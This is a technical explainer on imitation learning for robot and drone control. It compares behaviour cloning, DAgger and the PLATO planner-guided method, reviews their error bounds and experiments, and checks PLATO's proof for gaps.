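# Training control policies without running a partially trained policy on the machine

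## Who acts and who labels during training

Imitation learning teaches a machine a task by having it copy a person or algorithm that can already do it. Engineers use it for drones, robot arms and self-driving cars, often because showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula that rewards it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call the person or algorithm being copied the expert.

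The approach is risky on physical machines because training takes many rounds and the controller performs badly in the early ones. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016) warn in *PLATO* that a partially trained controller can take unreasonable and even unsafe actions, which on a mobile robot or a vehicle may destroy the machine or damage its surroundings. Some training methods let the controller act despite that risk. Others have the expert act until training is over, but then training never includes the consequences of the controller's own mistakes.

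In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues trained a controller to fly a 420-gram quadrotor between trees using a single forward-facing camera. A human pilot first flew the drone by joystick. The team used those flights to fit a controller that turned features of the camera image into a left-right velocity, while forward speed and height stayed fixed. The controller then flew the drone while the pilot kept steering with the joystick, but the software recorded the pilot's commands without sending them to the drone. If the drone headed for a trunk, the pilot's turn away from it went into the training data. The pilot could take over or force an emergency landing when a crash was close.

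### Acting and labelling

In the first flights of that project, the pilot flew the drone, and the pilot's actions also served as labels, the correct answers that the controller learned to reproduce. In the later flights, the pilot only supplied labels.

A policy is a rule that turns observations into control actions. For the forest drone it was a linear formula, and in most current work it is a neural network. Until training ends, the policy is also called the learner. Papers also use "teacher" and "supervisor" for the expert, although Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid "teacher" because it suggests knowledge distillation, in which one network copies the full output probabilities of another. A rollout is one run of a policy in the world or in a simulator. Data are on-policy if they come from states the learner reached by acting itself, and off-policy if someone or something else reached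 those states.

In behaviour cloning, the expert both acts and labels. The expert performs the task while a recorder saves each observation with the action the expert took, and standard supervised learning then fits a policy to these pairs. All of the data are off-policy, so a laboratory could finish recording before anyone designed the network.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, splits the jobs. The expert still supplies every label, but the learner does some or all of the acting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as a loop:

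1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. A new set of rollouts begins. At each time step the expert chooses the executed action with probability β, and the current learner chooses it otherwise.
3. The expert labels every state that the rollouts visited, whoever was in control at the time.
4. The program adds the new labelled states to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
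5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually with a smaller β. At the end the program keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

Because old data are kept, each new policy has to fit both the expert's original runs and the unusual states that earlier policies reached by mistake.

### How β declines

β is normally 1 in the first round, which makes that round identical to behaviour cloning. After that, β can shrink by a constant factor each round (for example 1, 0.5, 0.25), or it can drop straight to 0, so that the learner does all the acting from the second round. The theory only requires that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero.

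DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert giving up control almost entirely, which matters a good deal to anyone with expensive hardware. Because the program makes a fresh draw at every step, even a small β puts the expert in control for at least one step of most long rollouts. With β = 0.01 and 100 steps, the learner acts alone throughout in only about 37% of rollouts. Ross and colleagues bound the gap between the states in the mixed rollouts and the states the learner would reach alone, but that bound is trivial until β falls below one divided by the number of steps.

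The same paper compared schedules in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state. Stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds, the policy travelled 3,030 units on average when β was halved each round, and 2,980 when β dropped to 0 at once. A likely reason for this small difference is that early learners got Mario stuck against obstacles and filled the data with near-identical frames, whereas an occasional expert action freed him. Improvement was clearly slower when β shrank by a tenth per round, and the expert still chose about 13.5% of the actions in the twentieth round.

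*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that mixing policy and expert control by constantly switching between them makes the system oscillate, so human experts find it hard to give useful corrections.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

Letting a bad policy act during training corrects a mismatch in the data. Behaviour cloning trains on the states the expert visits, but the finished policy runs in the states it reaches by itself. This difference is called covariate shift. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes it as a gap between the training distribution, which comes from the expert, and the test distribution, which comes from the learner. Rollouts by the learner close the gap because they draw training states from the test distribution.

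*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) writes the finished policy's total error as the sum of two parts. The first is the policy's error on the states the expert visits, which ordinary supervised learning reduces. The second is the shift, which is how much larger the error becomes on the states the policy itself visits. A low error on recorded data, even on recordings held back from training, therefore shows only that the first part is small.

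Ross and colleagues saw the shift in the drone flights. A competent pilot steers around a tree early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller steered less accurately and sometimes ended up heading directly for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been. Avoiding the tree from there required a hard turn, which the recordings didn't contain. This sequence, in which a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar state where the policy makes a larger one, is called compounding error.

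Adding more expert recordings may not help if they resemble the existing ones. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer around a track that floats in space, where any serious error ends in a fall. A human expert provided the steering labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, falls per lap did not decrease with more data because the expert's laps were all much alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method called SMILe, which moves control from expert to learner by adding each new policy to a random mixture, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

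When the kart falls off the track in Super Tux Kart, the game puts it back in the middle, so falls do no harm. A real car that falls off a mountain road can't be reset this way. The result is therefore good evidence that policies learn recovery from on-policy data, but little evidence about whether collecting those data on a real vehicle would be acceptable.

### The two classic bounds

Theorists have quantified the problem. Let T be the number of control steps in a task (the horizon), and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a run is at most T. Let J be the expected total cost of a run.

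Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps, counted on the states the expert visits. An expert run of T steps then contains εT disagreements on average, so the chance that it contains at least one is no more than εT. After the first disagreement the policy may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost from then on, which is at most T. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

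J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

Some tasks reach this worst case, at least up to a constant factor. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but afterwards has to use its own previous prediction instead. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

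The bound behind DAgger starts from a different error rate. Here ε is the policy's disagreement with the expert on the states that the policy itself reaches. The bound also uses a recovery constant u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove it, Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Extending the policy's share by one step changes nothing when the two agree and adds at most u when they disagree. After T such extensions the policy is acting alone, and the sum is

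J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT.

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as when a drone hits a tree, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 10 and the DAgger bound allows 0.1. At T = 1,000 and the same error rate, the bounds allow 1,000 and 1, and 1,000 is the highest cost a run can have. These numbers illustrate how the bounds scale and are not forecasts for a robot. The full DAgger theorem also includes an additive constant that does not grow with T and could easily exceed 0.1 at T = 100.

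Several assumptions stand behind the comparison:

- **The two values of ε measure different things.** An error rate of 0.001 on an expert's tidy runs is easier to reach than 0.001 on everything the early learners visited. DAgger's ε is the loss of the best single policy on all of those states, and it is small only if some policy of the chosen type can match the expert there.
- **The training procedure must be "no-regret".** Its average loss over the rounds has to approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A linear controller with a suitable loss function can satisfy this, but a deep network generally comes without such a proof.
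- **There must be enough rounds.** With unlimited data per round the theorem asks for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The version for limited data asks for something on the order of u²T². The kart needed 15 rounds, so practice can be much kinder than the theory.
- **The guarantee covers some policy in the sequence.** This need not be the last one, which is why the loop ends with validation.

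The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly cautions that the improved bounds do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

### Later work on the quadratic bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning does not always need far more demonstrations than DAgger on long tasks, contrary to the lesson long drawn from the two formulas. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalises a policy for giving low probability to the action the expert took. They considered the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run, rather than the number of wrong steps.

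For a deterministic expert, one that always does the same thing in the same state, this chance is the same whether the expert or the policy is acting, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's states to the policy's states without adding error. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert is proportional to T divided by the number of demonstrations, with no T² term. They also proved that under these conditions no method, interactive or otherwise, can do better on every problem.

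This is consistent with the older theorem. The εT² bound allows for every disagreement falling in a different run and spoiling it. If disagreements cluster in a few runs, they spoil far fewer runs for the same ε.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning, and found that the cloned policy's normalised shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Their result requires a policy type that uses the same parameters at every time step, as most neural network policies do, and that can represent the expert exactly. The second condition is harder to meet on a robot, particularly when the expert has information that the policy lacks. In PLATO, the expert is a planner that knows the vehicle's true position and speed, but the policy has to work from a camera or a laser scanner, so a perfect copy may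 not exist.

The expert also has to be consistent, because quadratic dependence on T can return when the expert's choices are random, for interactive methods as well as for cloning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that with noisy expert feedback, interaction gives a polynomial dependence on the horizon, while learning from recordings alone gives an exponential one. When the expert is consistent and easy to copy, the case for letting the learner act is weaker than the 2010 formulas suggested, but it remains fairly strong when the expert is noisy or the policy can only approximate what the expert does.

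### Expert-only execution

A training method uses expert-only execution if the expert chooses every action sent to the machine during training. The table sorts methods by how much the learner's current abilities can affect what the machine does.

| Learner's influence on the executed action | Example | Who chooses the executed action | Who supplies the label | Expert-only execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
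| None | Behaviour cloning | Expert | Expert | Yes |
| Indirect | PLATO | Planner, with a penalty for departing from the learner | The same planner without the penalty | Yes |
| Indirect | DART | Expert, plus random noise sized to resemble the learner's errors | Expert, without the noise | Yes |
| Control under a gate | SafeDAgger, HG-DAgger | Learner or expert, as the gate decides | Expert | No |
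| Free control | DAgger | Learner, or a random mixture of learner and expert | Expert | No |

In DART, the software adds noise to the expert's action before it reaches the motors, and the expert responds to the result at the next step. The learner does not choose the action and influences it only through the size and direction of the noise. If an engineer fixed the noise in advance and never adjusted it to the learner, the learner would have no influence.

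A gate is a rule or a person that decides from moment to moment who controls the machine. SafeDAgger, as *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes it, uses a learned safety predictor, while HG-DAgger leaves the decision to a human expert. A gate can prevent many accidents, but between interventions the partially trained policy controls the machine, and protection depends on the gate reacting in time. The forest drone also had a gate, at least in practice, because the pilot could take over.

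DAgger uses β to choose at random whether the expert or the learner acts. This does not count as a gate because the choice doesn't depend on the situation, so the learner is as likely to get control in front of a tree as in an open field. The expert acts alone only in the first round, when β = 1.

Expert-only execution applies only to the training period and does not guarantee how the finished policy will perform. In Super Tux Kart, a human drove every training lap for behaviour cloning, but the resulting policy kept falling off the track however many laps the human added. DAgger let unfinished policies drive from the second lap and ended with one that stayed on the track. Expert-only execution does not guarantee safe training either, because the expert may be a tired pilot or a planner using a poor model of the vehicle, and can crash the machine.

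## PLATO: a planner that flies a simulated drone while the policy learns

An expert that is a computer program can adapt its flying to the learner at every control step, which would be hard for a human pilot. PLATO (Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization) depends on this. Kahn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the method in 2016 and revised the paper in 2017. A planning algorithm flies the drone and moves its actions towards the learner's wherever this barely worsens its flying. The learner sends no commands to the motors until training is over.

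The planner uses model-predictive control (MPC). It plans a short sequence of actions from the current state, using a model of how the vehicle moves, and sends only the first action to the motors. At the next time step it plans again from the vehicle's new state. This replanning lets it correct for disturbances and for moderate errors in the model.

A policy is useful even when a planner already flies well, because the planner needs the drone's exact position and speed and the location of every obstacle, none of which a drone has in an unfamiliar forest. Planning also takes time. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors*, Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2019) found that their planner slowed down as it looked further ahead, while a network trained to imitate it took about 0.0002 seconds per action regardless of the planning distance.

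### MPC-guided policy search and its resets

A year earlier, the same four Berkeley researchers had combined MPC with a learned policy in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (Zhang, Kahn and colleagues, 2015). The paper built on guided policy search, a family of methods in which an optimisation algorithm solves a task from several starting points and a neural network learns to reproduce the solutions. Earlier versions of guided policy search computed a complete controller before each flight and ran it without replanning, so the controller could crash the machine if the model of the machine was wrong.

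Zhang and colleagues still computed a path in advance from each starting point, but they used MPC to fly it. The MPC objective penalised straying from the states along the path and taking actions that the current learner was unlikely to take. After each batch of flights, the program trained the learner on the actions MPC had chosen and fitted a linear approximation of the learner around each path. The advance planning needed this approximation because the learner takes sensor readings as input, and the researchers had no formula for computing those readings from the drone's position.

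The PLATO paper tests the value of replanning by deliberately giving the planner a wrong model. In one simulated test, two rotors on the same side of the drone turned 8% faster or slower than commanded. Controllers computed in advance crashed 46 times while training around a single cylindrical obstacle and 76 times in a straight hallway. The full MPC method had no training crashes in either place, and none under the other model errors, which included a drone 50 grams heavier than expected.

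The finished policies performed less consistently. After training with the rotor fault, the full method's policy flew for an average of 95.7 seconds in a forest it had never seen, compared with 60.0 seconds for the policy trained with advance controllers. In a winding hallway, it lasted 28.5 seconds, while the policy from a simpler MPC variant lasted 51.1 seconds. A clean training record under a given planner is therefore weak evidence of how long the policy will fly afterwards.

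The method has a practical drawback on real hardware because each path and each linear approximation belongs to one starting point, and the drone has to return there for every new batch. The cylinder task used 18 starting points with four flights from each, which makes 72 placements per round over five rounds. Kahn and colleagues say the environment must be reset deterministically, meaning that every flight in a group begins from the same situation. A simulator does this easily, but someone with a real drone would have to do it by hand or build a system for it.

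PLATO plans from the drone's current position instead of using paths computed in advance. Training can then be one long flight through a building or a forest rather than a series of separate attempts, although a crash would still interrupt it.

### The algorithm

At time t the drone has a true state x, which the planner receives, and a set of sensor readings o, which the learner receives. Both planner and learner output a bell-shaped probability distribution over actions, with a mean and a spread. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. The planner minimises

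long-run cost + λ × KL(planner's distribution given x, learner's distribution given o).

The number λ sets how much a departure from the learner costs relative to flying badly. Training then runs as follows:

1. The planner solves this problem for the current state.
2. The program draws an action from the solution, to be sent to the motors.
3. The planner solves the problem a second time from the same state, without the KL term.
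4. The program stores the action from the second solution as the label, together with the sensor readings at that moment.
5. The drone carries out the action from step 2, and the cycle repeats until the round ends.
6. The program retrains the learner on all the labelled readings collected so far, and a new round begins.

The penalised solution partly follows the learner's mistakes, so it takes the drone to states that the learner would be likely to reach. The unpenalised solution gives the best available action for those states, including how to get back on course. If the penalised action were also used as the label, the learner would be copying a blend of the planner and itself. Coaching, a variant of DAgger, does something like this on purpose to give the learner easier targets.

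The KL term covers only the present step. To penalise disagreement further ahead, the planner would have to predict camera or laser readings at future positions, and PLATO assumes no model of the sensors. So the planner follows the learner to some extent now and plans to fly normally afterwards. Following a dangerous suggestion from the learner incurs little penalty under this objective as long as the planner can still correct it at the next step with little further penalty. The planner repeats this calculation at the next step.

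Step 6 retrains the learner by ordinary regression. It minimises the squared difference between the learner's mean action and the label, giving more weight to errors where the planner's distribution is narrow. The distribution is narrow where a small change in the action would raise the cost sharply, so the learner fits the labels most closely there.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the only action is a sideways velocity u, and the long-run cost of choosing it is (q/2)(u − u\*)², where u\* is the planner's best action and q sets how steeply the cost rises away from it. q is large beside a tree and small in open air, where many velocities are nearly as good as the best one.

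Let the learner's distribution have mean μ and variance σ². For two bell curves, the part of the KL divergence that depends on their means is (u − μ)²/(2σ²), so the planner's mean action minimises

(q/2)(u − u\*)² + (λ/2σ²)(u − μ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = (q·u\* + (λ/σ²)·μ) / (q + λ/σ²).

The executed mean is a weighted average of the planner's action and the learner's, and the learner's weight is (λ/σ²)/(q + λ/σ²). With λ = σ² = 1, this weight is 0.91 at q = 0.1 and 0.01 at q = 100.

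Suppose the planner alone would move away from a tree at 1 m/s (u\* = 1) and the learner would move towards it at the same speed (μ = −1). While the tree is far off and q = 0.1, the drone moves towards it at about 0.82 m/s, almost as fast as the learner would. Close to the trunk, where q = 100, the drone moves away at 0.98 m/s. In between, it passes through states that a good pilot would have avoided, and the unpenalised planner labels each of them with the correct action for getting out of it.

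The random part of the action also shrinks. Minimising over its variance gives λ/(q + λ/σ²), so the standard deviation falls from about 0.95 m/s in open air to 0.10 m/s beside the tree.

PLATO reduces the learner's influence when a mistake would be more serious, without a separate rule for switching control. DAgger doesn't do this, since β is the same whatever the situation. But PLATO's real planner handles four rotor speeds and many future steps, and q is only as accurate as the cost function and model used to compute it. For example, q stays small near an obstacle that is missing from the planner's map.

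The learner's uncertainty does not provide this protection. Kahn and colleagues gave the learner one fixed spread for all observations, so the penalty is just as strong when the sensor readings are unlike anything in the training data.

### What the planner sees and what the policy sees

In the PLATO experiments, the planner received 13 numbers describing the drone's position, orientation, speed and rotation, plus the distance to the nearest obstacle, which its cost function required. The learner received orientation, speed and rotation, but no position or map. To detect obstacles, it had either 30 laser distance readings spread over a half-circle in front of the drone or a greyscale camera image of 5 by 20 pixels.

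The planner can use privileged information because it runs only during training, which can take place somewhere with extra equipment. Motion-capture cameras on the walls can track the drone, or the drone can carry a better GPS receiver than the final product will have. The training data pairs each label with the sensor readings from the same instant, so the network learns to map readings to actions without receiving the true state. Nobody has to model the camera, which Zhang and colleagues consider much harder than modelling the drone's motion.

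The arrangement fails if the right action depends on something the sensors don't detect. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) measured how severe this can be. They trained an expert network in simulation to fly a drone among four pillars, using exact distances to the pillars. The learner had a forward-facing camera. The expert's task didn't require the camera to point in the direction of flight, so the expert often dodged pillars outside the camera's view.

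The experts in that study succeeded in over 98% of flights, but policies trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in 5% and those trained by DAgger in 8%. Letting the learner act hardly helped because the camera could not see what was behind it, however much on-policy data the learner collected.

Their remedy resembles PLATO's penalty. They subtracted the KL divergence between expert and learner from the expert's reward, and they also trained the expert's network directly to reduce the difference. The expert then learned to turn the drone so that the camera faced forwards, and the learner's success rate rose to 46%. The same system without the penalty terms reached 38%, so most of the gain over DAgger came from other parts of the design, mainly output layers that expert and learner shared. Each figure averages three training runs. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points with the penalty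 terms and 11 without them, so the penalty's own contribution on this task is uncertain.

PLATO's penalty could not have produced the same change, because it affects where the drone goes during training, while the labels still come from a planner that ignores what the learner can see. The cost function in Kahn and colleagues' experiments heavily penalised departures from a target orientation, which probably kept most obstacles within the half-circle covered by the lasers.

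### Simulated flights through a canyon and a forest

Kahn and colleagues trained policies in simulations of a winding canyon and a dense forest. The canyon walls changed direction at random every half metre, and the target speed was 6 m/s. The forest had cylindrical trunks a metre thick and on average 2.75 metres apart, and the target speed was 2 m/s. The drone had a radius of 42 centimetres, and the policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units.

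They compared PLATO with several alternatives:

- **Behaviour cloning.** Plain MPC flew the drone and supplied the labels, with no adaptation to the learner.
- **DAgger.** They tried four schedules for β. Three lowered it steadily from 1 to 0, reaching 0 at the last iteration, halfway through or a quarter of the way through. The fourth dropped it to 0 after the first iteration.
- **Coaching.** The drone flew as in DAgger, but PLATO's penalised planner supplied the labels.

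Each method was trained ten times with different random seeds. After every iteration, each of the ten policies flew 20 test flights, and the average time until a crash was recorded. Each point on the curves therefore summarises 200 flights from only ten policies. Test flights had a maximum length, so the measure can't distinguish between two policies that both reach it.

PLATO's policies improved faster than the others and ended up performing about as well or better. Some DAgger schedules reached a similar final flight time, but they took more iterations and crashed far more often during training. The evidence that PLATO reduces training crashes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better final policy.

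During training, PLATO averaged less than one crash per iteration, about the same as plain MPC. Since no learner influences plain MPC, the penalty seems to have added little danger. The planner and the difficulty of the courses better explain the crashes. On a real drone, a single crash can still end the training.

With DAgger and coaching, crashes became frequent once β fell and the learner flew more. Choosing the schedule for β carefully reduced them. But a schedule fixed in advance relies on the learner improving at a predictable rate, and an engineer would have to try several on a new machine to find a good one.

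Kahn and colleagues also trained policies that took a commanded velocity as an extra input, as if a user were steering. The commanded velocities were 1 to 2.5 m/s forwards and up to 1 m/s to either side. PLATO again did better than the earlier methods and had few training crashes.

### Changing the surroundings during training

Another experiment trained the drone in the canyon for 20 iterations and then moved it to a forest, with a target speed of 4 m/s and trees somewhat further apart than before. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per episode. The methods that let the learner fly crashed often, because a policy that has only followed canyon walls can't steer between trees.

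The planner had the positions of the trees from the moment of the switch, so the change barely affected it. The learner's suggestions suddenly became poor, but they had almost no weight wherever q, as used in the example above, was large. Kahn and colleagues describe this as an automatic shift towards off-policy behaviour. DAgger could have matched it only if someone had noticed the change and raised β again.

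The test suits PLATO's strengths and, as the paper concedes, may look contrived. The paper gives a more ordinary example, in which a drone collects data on several floors of a building and one floor has walls of a different colour. A camera policy that has flown well on every other floor could fail as soon as it enters that one. This is a reasonable worry for any method that gives the learner more control because of its past success. It also applies to PLATO's finished policy, which flies without the planner when it encounters new walls.

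### Choosing λ

A very small λ makes PLATO almost identical to behaviour cloning with MPC. A very large λ makes the planner do what the learner would do, and the results come close to DAgger's. The table continues the one-dimensional example with σ² = 1, a planner that would move away from the tree at +1 m/s, and a learner that would approach it at −1 m/s.

| λ | Learner's weight in open air (q = 0.1) | Executed mean in open air | Learner's weight near a tree (q = 100) | Executed mean near a tree |
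|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.82 m/s | 0.0001 | +1.00 m/s |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.82 m/s | 0.01 | +0.98 m/s |
| 100 | 0.999 | −1.00 m/s | 0.50 | 0 m/s |

At λ = 100 the drone no longer moves away from the trunk at all, and PLATO has no hard limit that prevents this. The learner still never chooses an action, so training formally satisfies expert-only execution, but it loses most of the safety that expert-only execution is meant to provide.

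Kahn and colleagues varied λ in the forest and found that a fairly broad range of values produced good policies. They treated λ as a setting to tune, although their convergence proof ties it to a limit on the distance between planner and learner. Tuning is safe in a simulator, but on a physical drone each value that turned out to be too high could cause a crash.

The strength of the pull also depends on σ², which the training procedure computes from the data by setting the learner's precision (one divided by the variance) to the average precision of the unpenalised planner's distributions. In the example, the planner's precision equals q. If half of the recorded steps have q = 0.1 and half have q = 100, then σ² is about 0.02, and λ = 1 gives the learner a weight of 0.33 near the tree instead of 0.01. The drone still moves away, but at a third of the planner's speed. The same λ can therefore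 produce more cautious flight with one set of recordings than with another.

Stevšić and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their planner balanced following the learner against staying on a path known to be free of obstacles, and they compared three weights for staying on the path. With a weight of 10, the finished policy had no collisions and a test error of 0.84 metres. With a weight of 0.1, the drone wandered far from the path during training, and the test error rose to 1.99 metres. With a weight of 25, the planner hardly followed the learner, and the test error was 2.55 metres. The policies trained with weights of 0.1 and 25 both collided in testing. When unfinished policies flew without the planner, the drone had collisions during training, and the team could not complete it.

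### What the planner needs, and a test on a real drone

PLATO needs at least a rough model of how the vehicle moves. For quadrotors, engineers can usually get one from basic physics and the manufacturer's specifications. Getting one would be harder for a robot hand handling soft objects, because contact forces are difficult to predict. The planner also needs the true state throughout training and a map of the obstacles, which limits training to places that are well mapped or have equipment to supply this information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that not every aerial manoeuvre can be performed in such a setup.

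The computation is heavy because each time step involves two planning problems. Only the penalised one has to be solved before the drone can act. A computer could solve the other after the flight, since its solution is used only as a label. Computers on the ground could also do the planning during training, so that the drone only has to run the small network once training is finished.

Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO only in simulation and name physical platforms as future work. They compared training methods under the same simulated conditions, so their results can't show how often MPC would crash a real drone, with real delays and tracking errors, in a canyon at 6 m/s.

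Stevšić and colleagues used a related method on a real quadrotor, the small commercial Parrot Bebop 2. They describe their planner's cost function as similar to PLATO's. Training alternated between flights in which the planner only followed an example path and flights in which it also tried to stay near the states the learner would have reached. The planner chose the actions in both kinds of flight, and the ordinary path-following planner computed the labels afterwards. Twelve short example paths were enough to train the policy.

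Their penalty covered the whole planning period, whereas PLATO's covers only the current action. The program simulated the learner over that period and compared the resulting positions with the planned ones. They made this change to improve safety during training. They could simulate the learner because they had a sensor model. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and software calculated what a 40-beam laser scanner would have measured from its position.

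The trained policy flew the real drone around a circular course with three obstacles without colliding. It also kept clear of a slowly walking person, although all the obstacles in training had been stationary. This is good evidence that a planner can fly a real machine while taking into account the actions a half-trained policy would choose. The experiment did not test PLATO's claim to learn from raw sensors without modelling them, because the laser readings were calculated.

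A laboratory with a good simulator can also protect its hardware by letting the learner crash in simulation. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) does this for a drone with an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness instead of full pictures. It trains with DAgger in the simulator and raises the learner's share of the actions as the learner's choices match the expert's more closely. Simulating the event camera at every step would be slow, so a substitute network that receives the same inputs as the expert flies in the learner's place.

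## What PLATO's proof guarantees and where it conflicts with safety

Kahn and colleagues prove that a policy trained with PLATO performs only a little worse than the planner it imitates, and that the gap grows in proportion to the length of the task. They say DAgger has the same guarantee, but that PLATO achieves it without letting the learner act. The proof assumes that the planner chooses nearly the same actions as the learner in every state. But when the learner's action would fly the drone into a tree, the planner has to choose a very different one to protect the drone.

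### The theorem

T and J mean the same as in the earlier bounds. Below, the expert is the planner without the KL penalty, which supplies the labels. The acting planner is the one with the penalty, which flies the drone. The theorem uses three more quantities:

- δ is the recovery constant, called u in DAgger's bound: the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over.
- ε₁ is the learner's training error, an upper limit on the KL divergence between learner and expert in the states of the training data.
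- ε₂ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the acting planner and the learner, in any state at all.

The result is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + δT√ε₁ + δT(T+1)√ε₁√ε₂.

The term δT√ε₁ comes from imperfect imitation and would remain even if the learner later visited exactly the states it had trained on. The term δT(T+1)√ε₁√ε₂, called the shift term below, accounts for the difference between the states the acting planner visited and the states the learner will reach alone.

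Neither term describes how the drone flies during training. The theorem bounds only the cost of the finished policy, so the case for PLATO's safety during training depends on the experiments and the design of the planner.

### The derivation in three steps

PLATO's proof begins like DAgger's, by extending the learner's share of the run one step at a time. Each extension adds to the cost at most δ times the probability that the learner and expert choose different actions, which Kahn and colleagues call the expected 0-1 loss. After T extensions, the extra cost is at most δ times the sum of these losses, measured on the states the learner reaches.

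PLATO has no data from those states, so the next step uses the states the acting planner visited instead. Kahn and colleagues adapt an argument from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a paper on reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error.

Suppose two copies of the drone start in the same place and meet the same gusts of wind, but the acting planner flies one and the learner flies the other. Each draws its actions at random from its own bell curve, and the draws match as often as the two curves allow. The chance of a mismatch is called the total variation distance. It is never larger than the square root of the KL divergence, so it is at most √ε₂ at each step. The drones stay in the same state until the first mismatch, so the chance that they have separated within t steps is at most t√ε₂.

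Let ℓ_max be the largest loss the learner can have in any single state. Moving from the learner's states to the acting planner's then adds at most 2t√ε₂ × ℓ_max at step t. Because 2(1 + 2 + … + T) = T(T+1), the extra cost of the finished policy is at most

δ × (sum of the losses on the acting planner's states) + δT(T+1)√ε₂ × ℓ_max.

In the last step, Kahn and colleagues substitute √ε₁ for ℓ_max and for each loss in the sum, which gives the theorem.

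An engineer cannot set ε₁ directly, since it depends on the network and the data, but can reduce ε₂ by increasing λ. Kahn and colleagues assume λ is large enough to make ε₂ on the order of 1/T². With ε₂ = 1/T² exactly, the shift term becomes δ(T+1)√ε₁, and the total extra cost grows in proportion to T. For T = 100, δ = 1 and ε₁ = 0.0001, imperfect imitation adds 1 and the shift adds 1.01, in a task where the highest possible cost is 100.

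### The maximum loss

The objections in this part and the next two come from checking the proof line by line, not from a published critique of PLATO. Other researchers have, however, raised the problem of continuous actions in response to the analysis of DAgger.

The assumptions do not justify substituting √ε₁ for ℓ_max. ε₁ bounds the learner's error on the training data, which contain only states that the acting planner visited. ℓ_max must also cover states that the learner would reach but the planner did not, because the shift term accounts for those states. The learner has not been trained on them, and its loss there could be as high as 1.

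With ℓ_max = 1, the shift term is δT(T+1)√ε₂. In the numerical example it rises from 1.01 to 101, which is more than the task's maximum total cost, so the bound is no longer informative. The shift term would stay constant as T grows only if ε₂ were of order 1/T⁴, which for a 100-step task means 0.00000001 instead of 0.0001.

Two tighter constants together reduce 101 to about 36. The factor of 2 in the state-distribution step is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and 1. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) also uses a sharper relation, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). The result is below the maximum cost, but it is still 36 times the contribution of imperfect imitation, and it still grows in proportion to T when ε₂ = 1/T².

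Ross and colleagues keep the maximum loss in their proof for DAgger, where it multiplies a penalty that depends on β, the expert's share of control. They let β fall towards zero, so the penalty is large only in the early rounds and its average over all rounds tends to zero. The proof is sound on this point because DAgger gradually gives up expert control. PLATO could do the same by raising λ from round to round, but the acting planner would then end up doing whatever the learner does.

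### Which learner the theorem describes

The theorem requires a single policy that is both close to the acting planner and accurate on the data the planner collected. Training produces a series of learners instead. In each round, the planner collects data while staying close to the current learner, and the program then trains a new learner on all the data collected so far. The old learner therefore meets the first condition, and the new learner meets the second.

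This is a reasonable description of the end of training, if the learner has almost stopped changing. DAgger's proof does not need this assumption, because it uses the no-regret property to link the policies of different rounds. PLATO's theorem has no term for the change from one learner to the next.

### Continuous actions

The 0-1 loss is also a problem when actions are continuous. Kahn and colleagues define it by drawing one action from the learner and one from the expert independently, with a loss of 1 if they differ. That works for a game controller with four buttons. But a rotor speed can take any value in a range, and two independent draws from bell curves will almost surely differ, if only slightly. The expected loss is then 1 in every state, even for a learner that has copied the expert's distribution perfectly.

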